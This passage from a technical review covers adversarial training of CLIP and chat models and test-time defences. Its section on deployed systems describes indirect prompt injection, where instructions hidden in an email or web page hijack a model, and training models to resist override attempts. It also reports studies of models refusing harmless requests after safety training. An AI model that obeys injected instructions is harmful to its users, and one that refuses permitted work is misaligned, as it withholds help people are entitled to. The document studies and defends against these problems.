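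Even the choice of harmless prompts can change the conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their hardened Llama-3-8B still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written to resemble harmful ones. On XSTest, a Llama-3-8B trained with their method answered only 44.4% of the harmless prompts. Excessive refusals are concentrated among requests that sound dangerous, so an easy test detects few of them.

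Refusals don't explain every fall in scores, however. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-20b on jailbreak prompts. The fixed target answers were the original model's refusals of the same requests without the jailbreak. The trained model's accuracy fell to single digits on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions. They report that it refused far too often, which may account for much of the collapse.

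They saw a smaller drop where refusal was not the goal. In this experiment, they added a user's wrong suggestion to multiple-choice questions and trained the model to answer as if the suggestion were absent. Training on fixed answers cost gpt-oss-20b between 15 and 35 points on the same three tests. An alternative method kept it within about 7 points of its original scores. In this version, the model writes its own response y to the altered prompt x̃, and training reduces, for each token,

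ln p(yₜ | x̃) − ln p₀(yₜ | x)

where p₀ is the original model and x is the unaltered prompt. The model therefore changes only where its own response differs from what the original would say to the clean prompt. Both versions used altered prompts, so the altered prompts alone can't explain the larger loss. Fixed answers are a more likely cause, because they also make the model copy wording it might not have chosen.

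### Reports on deployed systems

Google DeepMind used adversarial fine-tuning to defend Gemini 2.5 against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads while doing a task for a user. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how the team collected successful attacks, generated responses in which the model ignored the hidden instructions and did the user's task, and trained Gemini on these. To protect quality, they kept the responses close to what the model would normally write.

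According to the report, adversarial fine-tuning made Gemini more robust "without causing unacceptable trade-offs" in its main functions. As evidence of capability, it says one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on users' preferences, matching other top models at the time. This shows that the finished model was good, but not that adversarial fine-tuning left its capabilities intact, because the report has no score for the same model without that training. Gemini 2.5 improved on Gemini 2.0 in many ways, and those improvements could have hidden a loss.

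OpenAI has published a proper before-and-after comparison, though for an experimental model. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the instructions of whoever has more authority, such as the developer of an app, when a user or a web page tries to override them. Another model wrote new attacks throughout training. Average robustness on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The other results were:

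| Test | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Win rate against OpenAI's o1 on realistic chat questions | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Harmless requests similar to the training tasks | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Harmless requests from another dataset, TensorTrust | 0.91 | 0.90 |

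GPT-5-Mini kept its scores in science and mathematics but became somewhat worse in conversation, much like the small models tested by Xhonneux and colleagues. It didn't refuse more often, probably because some training tasks made harmless requests look forbidden and counted a refusal as a failure. Guo and colleagues also mixed in a small number of tasks to preserve other skills, such as writing and using tools. They didn't train a version on the same tasks without attacks, so the cause of the decline in conversation is unclear.

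Other developers' reports are less informative. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) announced that every user of the Atlas browser had received an adversarially trained model, but gave no capability scores. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6 but more often refuses harmless requests in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic also found very low rates of excessive refusal in Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on questions about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. It doesn't attribute these results to adversarial fine-tuning, and new models differ from old ones in too many ways for outsiders to tell whether fine-tuning was the cause.

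### Why CLIP loses more

The most important difference is probably how much of the model's behavior has to be robust. TeCoA attacks every training picture and trains CLIP to classify all of them correctly, so all of CLIP's visual abilities have to withstand attack. CAT and latent adversarial training attack only harmful prompts, and the correct response is nearly always a refusal. Neither method trains the model to answer questions about chemistry or history correctly while its embeddings are under attack. The 2021 text classifiers were closer to CLIP, since they had to classify every attacked text correctly.

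Ordinary data also protects chat models. Researchers can train on large public collections of conversations, or use them to check that the model still answers as it did before, whereas TeCoA has no such safeguard. This works best for abilities that the conversations require. A model could forget rare languages or obscure facts without the loss rising, just as CLIP forgot dishes and aircraft, and the usual tests would probably not detect it.

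Several of these studies also limited how much the model could change. Xhonneux et al. and Chen et al. used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, whereas TeCoA updates the whole image encoder.

Size may help too, since Mądry and colleagues found that robust networks need more capacity. The image encoder in most of the CLIP experiments has fewer than 100 million weights, while these openly released chat models have between 2 and 20 billion. But among the chat models, size doesn't predict the loss. CAT lowered the MMLU score of Gemma, which has 2 billion weights, by 0.6 points and that of the larger Mistral-7B by 3.6 points. Xhonneux and colleagues lacked the computing power to test models with 70 billion weights.

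Latent adversarial training does not guarantee that knowledge survives. Sheshadri and colleagues also used it to remove chosen knowledge from language models, and found that it made the knowledge harder to relearn.

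## Does adversarial training from the start avoid the problem?

Adversarial pre-training avoids much of the damage that adversarial fine-tuning does to CLIP, but the resulting model still makes more mistakes on difficult pictures than a standard model of its size. It is hard to say how much making a model robust lowers its clean accuracy, because the best estimate ranges from about 3 to 13 points depending on the standard model and the tests.

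A model that faces attacks from the start of its training has no earlier knowledge to overwrite, so forgetting can't explain its errors. This gives a way to split the loss from fine-tuning in two. Let S be the clean accuracy of a standard model, P that of an adversarially pre-trained model, and F that of a standard model after adversarial fine-tuning. Then

S − F = (S − P) + (P − F)

The first gap, S − P, estimates the loss that comes with robustness itself, and P − F estimates the loss that better training could have avoided. These estimates are valid only if the models match in size, data and training length, and if P and F are equally robust. If P is more robust than F, P − F understates the avoidable loss.

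### Robust features that transfer

The first encouraging evidence came from classifiers trained only on ImageNet. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained networks from scratch with and without adversarial attacks, froze them, and fitted a new linear classifier for each of 12 other tasks. The adversarially trained (robust) networks had higher average accuracy on all 12, though some differences were tiny. They scored 81.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 60.1% for standard networks, but only 92.1% against 91.9% on pet breeds. The robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet itself. With one architecture, the robust version scored 56.8% on ImageNet and the standard version 73.7%, but the robust version did slightly better after transfer to CIFAR-10.

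So adversarial training can produce features that work well on tasks outside its training data. But Salman and colleagues chose the best attack strength for each task, and for most tasks it was about a tenth of the best strength for CIFAR-10. They suggest that tasks with finely divided classes need weaker attacks. If two classes differed only by a change of less than ε in one pixel, training against attacks of size ε would teach the network to ignore that change. The networks that transferred best to such tasks were therefore only mildly robust.

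*Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning* (2020) applied adversarial training to models that handle both images and text, perturbing their embeddings in pre-training as well as fine-tuning. Performance improved on every benchmark, but the training was slow, which made it hard to use at larger scale.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvXL, which made larger runs practical by training first on shrunken pictures with one or two attack steps, and then briefly on full-size pictures with three. The runs used up to a billion captioned web images and ended with adversarial training on ImageNet. The largest model, with about a billion weights, scored 83.9% on clean ImageNet pictures and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 78.9% and 59.6% for the previous best robust model. Clean and robust accuracy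 rose together as the model, data and training grew, so a developer who can also add scale does not have to give up clean accuracy to gain robustness.

Those ImageNet scores are not zero-shot, but *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested AdvXL on varied zero-shot benchmarks and found that it kept strong, CLIP-like performance, while robust classifiers trained only on ImageNet transferred poorly. This contrast shows the value of web-scale pre-training but not the effect of adversarial training, because a classifier trained only on ImageNet would lack CLIP's breadth even without adversarial training.

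### How ΔCLIP learns

ΔCLIP is the most direct test so far. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained it on DataComp-1B, about 1.3 billion web pictures with captions. As in AdvFLYP, the image encoder learned to match attacked pictures with their captions. Half of the captions came from the web, and a language model wrote the other half. The training also included writing captions.

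The run had three stages:

| Picture size (pixels) | Pictures processed | Attack steps | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 | 5.12 billion | 2 | 4/255 |
| 224 × 224 | 512 million | 3 | 4/255 |
| 336 × 336 | 128 million | 4 | 8/255 |

Only the image encoder learned under attack. The text encoder came from ordinary training on the same schedule, and stayed frozen.

The next table compares ΔCLIP with the CLIP model ViT-L/14 and two versions of it adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet at 4/255. The number after each slash is robust accuracy at 4/255, measured on 1,000 images per dataset with the first two attacks in AutoAttack. A higher-resolution version of the standard CLIP model scored zero under these attacks on every dataset.

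| Dataset | CLIP (clean) | TeCoA | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.5% | 74.9% / 42.5% | 70.8% / 35.4% | 74.8% / 60.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 70.8% | 19.8% / 3.0% | 23.7% / 2.6% | 46.1% / 21.6% |
| ObjectNet | 68.9% | 39.6% / 13.1% | 43.9% / 9.7% | 63.3% / 42.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | 78.4% / 29.7% | 76.3% / 27.2% | 95.1% / 68.0% |
| StanfordCars | 77.9% | 37.8% / 8.5% | 63.8% / 12.7% | 91.7% / 88.0% |
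| Flowers102 | 79.2% | 38.4% / 12.4% | 58.0% / 12.2% | 77.0% / 66.8% |
| FGVCAircraft | 31.6% | 11.8% / 2.0% | 22.0% / 2.4% | 40.3% / 30.4% |
| EuroSAT | 62.6% | 22.5% / 6.5% | 18.2% / 11.1% | 37.8% / 5.0% |

On ImageNet, ΔCLIP is 17.5 points more robust than TeCoA, which the paper rounds to about 20, even though TeCoA trained on ImageNet's labels and ΔCLIP did not. The advantage is much larger on cars, flowers and aircraft, which require the kinds of fine distinction that adversarial fine-tuning damaged most. The exception is EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where ΔCLIP's robust accuracy is below the 10% that guessing would give, despite its training on a billion web pictures.

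ΔCLIP's result for cars looks suspiciously good. Under attack, it loses less than four points when telling apart 196 car models, but 27 points on CIFAR-10's ten simple classes. Both attacks in the test follow gradients, so it would be useful to check the result with AutoAttack's Square Attack, which doesn't use them.

ΔCLIP also works better in LLaVA than the fine-tuned encoders do. On POPE, the object hallucination test, LLaVA scored 84.8 with ΔCLIP, 77.8 with FARE, 75.0 with TeCoA and 85.9 with a standard encoder. On questions about text in pictures, it scored 45.1 with ΔCLIP, 27.1 with FARE, 20.4 with TeCoA and 46.1 with the standard encoder. Part of ΔCLIP's advantage probably comes from resolution. ΔCLIP and the standard encoder process pictures 336 pixels wide, whereas the TeCoA and FARE encoders use 224. *Double Visual Defense* suggests that this may be why the fine-tuned encoders missed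 some small traffic lights.

### The two gaps

*Double Visual Defense* describes the cost in clean performance as "little-to-no". That holds against OpenAI's CLIP, but ΔCLIP's image encoder is about twice as large and learned from different data. A closer match is a standard model from Li, Wang and Xie (2023), in *CLIPA-v2*. It has the same design, H/14, and also learned from DataComp-1B, finishing with pictures 336 pixels wide. This is how the two models compare on clean images:

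| Dataset | CLIPA-v2 | ΔCLIP | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.8% | 74.8% | 7.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 75.6% | 66.7% | 8.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 94.4% | 91.3% | 3.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 72.8% | 68.3% | 4.5 |
| ObjectNet | 77.4% | 63.3% | 14.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 82.7% | 46.1% | 36.6 |

Without ImageNet, which the fine-tuned models trained on, CLIPA-v2 averages 80.6%, ΔCLIP 67.1% and FARE 53.3%. Subtracting these averages gives 13.4 points lost to robustness itself and 13.8 points of avoidable loss. But the FARE model started from OpenAI's CLIP, which averages only 71.4% on these datasets. It lost 18.0 points from that starting point, so the subtraction counts weaknesses that CLIP already had as losses from fine-tuning.

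It is fairer to measure each robust model against a standard model of its own kind, and then compare the losses. ΔCLIP's loss estimates the price of robustness, and whatever FARE or TeCoA lost beyond that was avoidable. The result depends heavily on which standard model stands in for an unattacked ΔCLIP. The other obvious candidate is the H/14 model from OpenCLIP, an open project that retrains CLIP on public data. Wortsman (2023), in *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP*, reports its scores on more datasets:

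| Standard model | Test datasets | Price of robustness | Avoidable loss, FARE | Avoidable loss, TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPA-v2 | five ImageNet variants | 13.4 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| OpenCLIP | five ImageNet variants | 4.0 | 14.1 | 17.0 |
| OpenCLIP | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech101, cars, aircraft | 2.6 | 9.8 | 19.2 |

By this calculation, between a quarter and four fifths of FARE's loss was avoidable. CLIPA-v2 is the better match on data and resolution. Comparing with OpenCLIP probably understates the performance lost to robustness, because OpenCLIP was trained on a different web dataset and takes smaller images.

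However, CLIPA-v2 has advantages of its own. It processed 13.4 billion pictures, compared with ΔCLIP's 5.8 billion. In an earlier version of its training, a fivefold increase from 2.56 billion pictures raised ImageNet accuracy by 3.8 points, so the difference in training length may account for about two points. CLIPA-v2 also used only web captions. *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (2024), which introduced the machine-written captions that ΔCLIP used, found that training on an equal mixture of these and web captions lowered a smaller CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy from 69.7% to 67.2%. With a larger text encoder, the mixture reached 68.5%. If the effects of training length and captions carry over and add up, they explain roughly half or more of the seven-point gap on ImageNet, leaving two to four points that robustness could explain.

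Captions can also hide a loss in performance. ΔCLIP and CLIPA-v2 both score 49.2% on the COCO dataset at finding the right picture for a caption. But the mixed captions raised the smaller model's score on this task by five points, so ΔCLIP should have scored higher than CLIPA-v2.

These corrections can't plausibly account for the 37 points that ΔCLIP loses on ImageNet-A. Xing and colleagues' fine-tuned models also lost accuracy sharply there, whether they had trained on ImageNet or on web pictures. ΔCLIP was trained adversarially from the start and had nothing to forget, so much of the damage on such pictures probably comes from robustness itself. Most of the loss on cars and aircraft, however, looks avoidable.

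ΔCLIP and FARE also differ in robustness and size, which affects the comparison with fine-tuning. ΔCLIP is more than twice as robust as FARE on the five ImageNet variants (50.6% against 21.4%), so the avoidable loss at equal robustness should be higher than the table suggests. ΔCLIP's larger size has the opposite effect, because it may account for some of the lead. When the AdvXL team replaced a ViT-L/16 with the larger H/14 on the same dataset, clean accuracy rose by 1.8 points and robust accuracy by 2.2. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found across 36 vision models that a tenfold increase in size reduced attackers' success by 13.4% on average, compared with 3.2% for a tenfold increase in data. Doubling the size would therefore explain only a small part of ΔCLIP's lead. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) has the same size mismatch,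 since it compares AdvXL encoders of 632 million and one billion weights with FARE encoders of 304 million.

The standard image encoder needed for the ideal comparison may already exist. The team trained ΔCLIP's text encoder on clean data with the same schedule, presumably alongside such an image encoder. Comparing the standard encoder's accuracy with ΔCLIP's would show almost directly how much accuracy is lost to robustness, but the paper doesn't report the standard encoder's accuracy. Fine-tuning that encoder with FARE would then show how much loss is avoidable.

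### The cost, and what happens when the attack changes

Each attack step needs an extra forward and backward pass through the network, so a two-step attack roughly triples the computation for a training update. *Double Visual Defense* puts the usual increase at five to ten times. Using small images helped ΔCLIP avoid much of this extra computation. If computation grows with the number of pixels, training on 5.8 billion full-size images with four attack steps would have taken about nine times as much as ΔCLIP's three training stages.

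ΔCLIP's training run took about a week on a "TPU v4-512 pod", a cluster of Google's AI chips. Each v4 chip has two cores, according to Google Cloud. If the 512 counts cores, as it does in Google Cloud's names for a later chip, the run used 256 chips for about 43,000 chip-hours. CLIPA-v2 took 8,640 chip-hours on graphics chips and cost an estimated $13,613. At the same hourly price, ΔCLIP would have cost about $68,000. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the two kinds of chip have different prices and the figure leaves out the text encoder and any failed runs. A medium-sized company could afford such a run for a model like CLIP, but many university groups could not.

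The objection is much stronger for the largest foundation models, because almost no one could afford to pre-train them at even three times the usual cost. Large adversarial runs can also be unstable. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* that the loss could start to oscillate when they scaled up training on ImageNet, which led the model to overfit to the attacks.

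A model may not need to be retrained from scratch to resist a new kind of attack. AdvXL trained models only against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, but *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* also tested them against attacks with two other limits. The largest model kept 70.4% accuracy when the limit applied to the overall (Euclidean) size of the change, and 46.7% when it applied to the sum of all the pixel changes. Some protection carries over, but it is far from complete, and neither test covers attacks such as a visible sticker on an object.

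Larger changes to the picture are a more serious problem for ΔCLIP. When attackers could alter pictures by up to 16/255, they made LLaVA output a chosen sentence in 55% of attempts with ΔCLIP, not much better than the 65% with FARE. The team then trained all of LLaVA on pictures that had been altered, by up to 8/255, to make it predict the wrong next word. This took a day and a half on 32 graphics chips and cut the attackers' success to 3.3%. It also lowered LLaVA's score for captioning clean pictures from 120.1 to 108.6, so adversarial fine-tuning still does some harm when the model is already robust. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, the same training made the model collapse completely.

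A developer can therefore do adversarial pre-training once and adapt the model later with much less compute. The range of training sizes between the two approaches is also largely untested. Xing and colleagues used a million web pairs for AdvFLYP, while ΔCLIP processed nearly six billion pictures. Adversarially training a standard CLIP on a hundred million pairs would show how much of ΔCLIP's advantage a developer can get without starting from random weights.

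## Can other defences take over part of the work?

Several defences make CLIP much harder to fool without changing its weights, and some barely reduce its clean accuracy. But most of the protection disappears when the attacker knows about the defence. These defences can partly replace adversarial fine-tuning when the attacker doesn't know about them, but in published tests they have not replaced it when the attacker does.

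### How a test-time counterattack works

The test-time counterattack by Xing, Zhao and Sebe turns the attacker's own method on a suspicious picture. It relies on an effect they call "false stability". When they added faint random noise to pictures that PGD had altered, the embeddings moved less than those of clean pictures did. Only stronger noise dislodged them. The defence uses this as a warning sign:

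1. Add random noise δ₀ of up to 4/255 per pixel value to the incoming picture x. Compute τ, the distance the embedding moves divided by its original length.
2. If τ is at least 0.2, treat the picture as clean and classify it with the noise still in it.
3. If τ is below 0.2, start from δ₀ and run a few steps of PGD to find the change δ, still within 4/255, that makes ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ as large as possible.
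4. Average the changes from all the steps, add the average to the picture and classify the result.

The defender doesn't know the correct label, and step 3 doesn't need it, because the picture's own embedding is the reference point. The average in step 4 favours later steps. With N steps, the change after step i gets the weight

wᵢ = exp(βi) / Σⱼ exp(βj), with j running from 0 to N

For N = 2 and β = 2, the weights are 1.6% for the initial noise, 11.7% for the first step and 86.7% for the second.

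Xing, Zhao and Sebe chose the threshold of 0.2 using only clean images, so it doesn't depend on knowing the attack. Raising it to 0.4 increases average robust accuracy from 39.2% to 44.5% but lowers clean accuracy from 59.8% to 47.8%, because the defence then counterattacks many harmless pictures. This also happens on ImageNet at 0.2, because its clean pictures have unusually low values of τ, and accuracy on them falls from 59.7% to 49.4%.

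It is less clear why attacked pictures should be stable. Xing, Zhao and Sebe argue that PGD follows the direction in which the embedding responds most strongly, and that random noise has only a tiny component in that direction. This explains why noise has little effect on an attacked picture, but not why it has less effect than on a clean one, since its component in any single direction is just as tiny there. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) raises a different objection, that moving an embedding away from a wrong answer doesn't necessarily move it towards the right one.

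### What 39% robust accuracy means

Over 16 datasets, the counterattack raised CLIP's robust accuracy against ten-step PGD at 1/255 from 2.70% to 39.17%, while clean accuracy fell from 61.51% to 59.75%. Random noise of the same size gave only 3.86% robust accuracy, so nearly all the benefit comes from the search in step 3. TeCoA, fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, had 26.54% robust and 40.25% clean accuracy in the same tests, so the counterattack looks better on both measures.

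The two robust scores are not comparable, though. In both tests, the attacker knew the weights of the deployed model. TeCoA's weights are its whole defence, so the attacker could take all of it into account. With the counterattack, the attacker prepared the picture for plain CLIP and did not plan for the defender altering it afterwards. To test TeCoA on equal terms, we would have to prepare the attacks on the original CLIP and then show those pictures to TeCoA, which would probably classify far more of them correctly.

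TinyImageNet is also an unusually damaging dataset for fine-tuning. On the 14 datasets used to test AdvFLYP, the counterattack's published scores average 38.2% robust accuracy and 61.0% clean accuracy. AdvFLYP with both penalties averages 37.7% and 55.8%, and its robust score comes from AutoAttack with full access to the defence. The counterattack's advantage over good fine-tuning is therefore about five points of clean accuracy, and its robustness is less well tested.

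An attacker could realistically know CLIP's weights but not the defence. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* that anyone can download CLIP, while companies usually keep their defences private. Assuming that the attacker doesn't know the defence is reasonable for a company that runs the model on its own servers, at least until someone guesses which published defence it uses. The assumption doesn't hold if the company distributes the whole system.

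### Attackers who know about the defence

Defences of this kind have a poor record. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, retested nine defences that run an optimisation while the model is in use. They assumed that the attacker knew the model and the defence but couldn't predict the defence's random choices, so they averaged the attack's gradients over many runs. Where part of a defence had no usable gradient, they computed the gradient through a simple substitute. They also used attacks that need only the model's final answers.

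All nine defences were weaker than their developers had reported, and four of them made a robust classifier slightly less robust. The table shows four of the nine, tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Hedge Defense and Anti-adversary are the most similar to the counterattack, since both alter the input image by following a gradient. The other two also alter the image, using an extra network.

| Defence | Robust accuracy reported by its developers | Robust accuracy when retested | Same classifier with no defence | Running time |
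|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge Defense | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 times as long |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times as long |
| Purification by Yoon et al. | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times as long |
| Purification by Shi et al. | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times as long |

The last two rows are more relevant to CLIP, because it also has almost no robustness of its own. They show that a test-time defence can give an undefended model some protection, but perhaps only half or a tenth of what the first tests suggest. Croce and colleagues broke Anti-adversary with an attack that used only the predicted labels, so keeping the defence secret would not have helped.

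Xing, Zhao and Sebe discuss this danger in an appendix. If φ(x) is the picture after the counterattack, an informed attacker can look for the altered picture that maximises the loss on φ(x) instead of on x. This is awkward to compute, because φ contains an optimisation of its own, so they approximate it with a single step:

φ(x) ≈ x + δ₀ + η·∇‖f(x + δ₀) − f(x)‖

where η is the step size.

Xing, Zhao and Sebe reported no results for this attack, but Su and Balogh tested the counterattack against two attackers who knew about it. On six datasets at 4/255, the counterattack's average robust accuracy was 16.5% when the attacker ignored the defence. It fell to about 1% under an attack designed to stop the counterattack from moving the embedding, and to less than 3% under another that combined the classification loss with a large movement of the embedding. Su and Balogh have a rival method to promote,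 and the attack they attribute to Xing, Zhao and Sebe differs somewhat from the one in the appendix. Even so, both attacks removed nearly all the protection, and a better attack could only lower the scores. Nobody seems to have published the same test at 1/255, the budget for the 39% figure.

### Stronger attacks that ignore the defence

The counterattack can also fail against an attacker who doesn't know about it. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) describes it as fragile under strong attacks because it starts from an image that the attacker has already corrupted, and because its yes-or-no check on τ can't adjust to the severity of the corruption. On some datasets, τ rises as attacks get stronger and then falls again, so no fixed threshold works for all of them. Against 100-step PGD at 4/255, the counterattack averaged only 6.8% robust accuracy on ten datasets.

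Liu and colleagues ran 100-step PGD with the same budget on the same ten datasets and measured 27.2%. Neither paper explains the difference, but judging by the clean scores, the two tests may have used different numbers of counterattack steps. In the test by Liu and colleagues, clean accuracy on pet breeds fell to 61.0%, which is closer to the 64.7% that Xing, Zhao and Sebe had measured with five steps than to the 83.4% they had measured with two. In the other paper, clean accuracy fell by only 2.3 points on average, which is more like the effect of two steps. If so, the defence needs five steps to withstand a strong attack, and a defender has to know in advance that the attack will be strong. Xing, Zhao and Sebe recommend no more than three steps when the strength of the attack is unknown.

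The original result holds up better at 1/255. In *Defending CLIP via Noise-Induced Feature Dynamics for Training-Free, Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness*, Brahma and Biswas tested the counterattack against 100-step PGD on nine datasets and measured an average of 32.3%. The ten-step scores that Xing, Zhao and Sebe published for those datasets average 34.5%.

Several newer methods try to fix these weaknesses. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds random directions to each step to widen the search, and sets the counterattack's strength by averaging over several noisy copies of the picture. At 4/255, this version had 31.0% robust accuracy on 16 datasets, compared with 21.2% for the original. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* counterattacks several slightly rotated, shifted or blurred copies of the picture and combines the answers. It reached 45.2% on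 the ten datasets where the original had 6.8%. All these figures come from attacks that don't take the defence into account.

### When attacked pictures score higher than clean ones

Two other successors have results that look too good, because their robust accuracy is higher than their clean accuracy. Su and Balogh's method, ATAC, had 80.9% robust and 60.2% clean accuracy on 13 datasets at 4/255. Liu and colleagues' method, DBD, had 93.8% robust and 67.8% clean accuracy on ten datasets with a larger version of CLIP.

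Both methods make altered copies of a picture, for example by flipping or rotating it, and compare the copies' embeddings with the original's. If the picture is clean, the copies' embeddings shift in different directions, but if it has been attacked, they mostly shift in the same direction, because the alterations partly undo the attack. The defence then moves the embedding further in that direction.

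This can beat clean accuracy because the attack reveals the correct label. PGD uses that label to push the picture away from the right caption, so reversing the push leads back to that caption, even for pictures that CLIP would have got wrong without an attack. Liu and colleagues found that DBD correctly classified 96% of such pictures in Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects. When they based the attack on CLIP's own predictions instead of the correct labels, DBD's robust accuracy on six datasets was 66.8%, just below the clean accuracy of 67.5%. ATAC depends more heavily on the information revealed by the attack. Its average on six datasets fell from about 81% to 35% when the attack pushed pictures towards a chosen wrong label instead of just away from the right one.

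One of Su and Balogh's own tests shows how weak the standard attack, PGD, is here. When they raised the budget to 127.5/255, half of the full range, ATAC's accuracy rose to 89%. With that budget, an attacker could turn every picture the same plain grey, and no classifier could do better than guess. PGD therefore missed an attack that would have worked on every dataset, and the 89% is not evidence that the defence works.

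Both teams also tried attacks designed for their own methods. ATAC's score fell from more than 75% to less than 8% on six datasets, and DBD's fell from 99.4% to 1.3% on Caltech101 at 4/255. However, DBD kept 50.8% against such an attack at 1/255 with a different version of CLIP. TeCoA scored 64.1% on the same dataset with the same model and budget, but its clean accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 90.1% for DBD. DBD's result at 1/255 is the best evidence I have seen that a test-time defence can usefully resist an attacker who knows about it. It covers only one easy dataset and a ten-step attack, so the true figure may be lower.

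The original CLIP, with no defence, still correctly classified more than 80% of the images that defeated DBD. Comparing CLIP's answers with and without the defence would therefore detect most of these attacks, but an attacker could evade this check by targeting both answers at once.

### Learned prompts and purification

Another group of defences changes the captions. Adversarial prompt tuning, or APT, leaves both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and learns a few artificial words to insert into every caption. It needs some labelled pictures from the task, and training took about 23 minutes on a dataset of human actions. After training, it adds no computation to a query, because the developer can compute the caption embeddings once and store them.

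In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, APT trained on 16 labelled pictures per class and averaged 56.1% clean and 22.0% robust accuracy on ten datasets at 4/255. TeCoA averaged 32.8% and 11.4%, but it hadn't seen any pictures from those tasks. APT still lowered accuracy on Food101 from 78.7% to 33.3%, even though it had trained on pictures of food. This loss can't be forgetting, because the encoders hadn't changed, and the developer can reverse it by deleting the learned words.

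Test-time prompt tuning learns new words for each incoming picture instead. R-TPT makes dozens of altered copies of the picture, adjusts the words until CLIP gives more confident answers, and combines the answers, giving less weight to copies whose embeddings are outliers. It needs no labelled data and doesn't change the encoders' weights. R-TPT averaged 60.2% clean and 38.1% robust accuracy in the same comparison, against an attacker who did not account for the defence. TAPT is similar but learns additions to both the picture and the caption inputs, and pulls the picture's features towards statistics the developer computes in advance.

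These methods are slow. In Su and Balogh's measurements, plain CLIP took 3.6 seconds to classify 1,000 pictures, the counterattack took 20.7 seconds and R-TPT took 916 seconds, about 250 times as long as plain CLIP. Liu and colleagues used half as many copies for R-TPT and still found it more than 20 times slower than the counterattack. A moderation service that checks millions of pictures a day could probably use the counterattack, but R-TPT would probably be too slow.

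Purification tries to remove the attacker's changes before classification. Earlier methods cleaned the picture, often with a generative model that needed many steps. CLIPure instead cleans the embedding, moving it towards values that are more likely for a normal picture. One version estimates this likelihood with a diffusion model, and another uses cosine similarity. Neither version changes CLIP's weights. An embedding in the smaller versions of CLIP has 512 numbers, compared with about 150,000 pixel values for the picture, so each cleaning step should take relatively little compute. The purification results in the table above are a reason to test such methods against informed attackers before relying on them.

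### Combining counterattacks with fine-tuning

A developer can also run the counterattack on an adversarially fine-tuned model. Xing, Zhao and Sebe tried this with three such models at 1/255. The attacker knew the fine-tuned weights but not the counterattack. The attack lowered accuracy, and the last column shows what share of that loss the counterattack recovered, calculated from their averages.

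| Model | Clean accuracy, before and after adding the counterattack | Robust accuracy, before and after | Share of the attack's damage recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.5% → 59.8% | 2.7% → 39.2% | 62% |
| FARE | 51.0% → 49.9% | 20.00% → 33.85% | 45% |
| TeCoA | 40.3% → 39.8% | 26.54% → 29.06% | 18% |
| PMG-AFT | 42.3% → 41.9% | 28.8% → 30.8% | 15% |

Xing, Zhao and Sebe attribute the difference to the encoder's sensitivity to small changes. The counterattack relies on this sensitivity, and FARE preserves it better than TeCoA or PMG-AFT does. Jiang and colleagues found that the gains from their own counterattack varied across the same three models, and they suggest the same explanation.

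TeCoA also leaves the counterattack fewer errors to correct, but that can't be the full explanation, because the last column shows that the counterattack also recovered a much smaller share of the damage. Giving the counterattack a larger budget on TeCoA, so that it moves the embeddings as far as it does on FARE, would help test why. If it then recovered as much as on FARE, the limit would be how far the embeddings move, not the quality of the encoder.

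Against this uninformed attacker, the original CLIP with the counterattack beat all the combinations on both measures, so there was no point in combining the defences. The reason to add fine-tuning is that it should still protect the model after an informed attacker has got past the counterattack. Xing, Zhao and Sebe didn't test this, and it isn't guaranteed. Hedge Defense was meant for classifiers that were already robust, yet it lowered robust accuracy by two points when Croce and colleagues retested it. The combination also needs more memory, because the fine-tuned encoders barely react to the noise and the developer has to keep the original encoder to compute τ.

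### When adversarial fine-tuning alone is enough

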